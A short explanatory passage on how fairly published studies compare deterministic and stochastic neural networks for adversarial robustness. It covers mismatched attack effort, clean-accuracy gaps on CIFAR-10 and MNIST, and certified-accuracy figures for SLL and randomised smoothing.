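Dbouk and Shanbhag's comparison appears to match the network, data, budget and attack effort more closely than any from 2025 or 2026. Many published figures that seem to compare the two kinds of design also reflect some other difference.

Figures from papers on stochastic networks aren't comparable with RobustBench results. The leaderboard excludes stochastic networks, and many of the papers use a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Running the standard AutoAttack on both deterministic and stochastic networks doesn't make the test fair, because the attack doesn't average over random draws.

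Tan and colleagues compared deterministic and stochastic binary networks that were poorly matched in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic network reached 87.6% and the stochastic one 64.7%. The gap was smaller on MNIST, at 98.9% and 96.7%. The C&W attack also searched for the best value of its main setting on the deterministic networks but used a single value on the stochastic ones, which may explain part of the stochastic networks' apparent advantage under C&W.

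Certified accuracy does not depend on how much effort an attacker makes. On CIFAR-10, Dhar and colleagues list 49.9% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 for SLL, a deterministic design that limits how much each layer can enlarge a change. An adaptive form of randomised smoothing reaches 51.4%, and plain smoothing 43.4%. These methods build and train their networks differently, so the gaps can't be attributed to randomness. The smoothing certificate also applies to the vote over all possible noisy copies of an input, which is a fixed classifier that the random draws only estimate.
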